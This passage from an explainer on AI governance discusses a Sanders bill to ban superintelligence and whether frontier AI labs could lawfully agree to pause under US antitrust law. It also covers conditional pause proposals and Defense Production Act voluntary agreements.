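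*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the White House could be unreceptive to any regulation. The sponsors will also have to reintroduce the bill, because unfinished bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January.

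### If companies agreed to stop among themselves

With no law expected soon, the leading developers might try to agree on a halt themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm, but they normally condemn agreements to limit output without considering any justification. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint halt would look like such an agreement, because rivals would be promising not to develop or sell products.

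Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerously cheap engineering, because Congress had decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks judges might treat catastrophic risks from AI differently. But a company's lawyers would also have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state attorneys general who could sue even if the federal government did not.

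The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a developer stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that others then stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement to prosecute. A formal contract among the companies carries the most risk. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor carry an intermediate risk, because one company's failed test would still reduce another's output. The promises, inspections and penalties that would make a halt credible would also be good evidence of an unlawful agreement.

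Companies are free to lobby together for a law requiring them all to stop. Felstead notes that such a law would largely remove the antitrust problem, since obeying a legal duty is not a conspiracy. Alternatively, Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements that serve national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against federal and state antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. The government set up such an agreement for medical supplies in August 2020. Officials could prepare one for AI in advance, but companies could still refuse to join or leave later.
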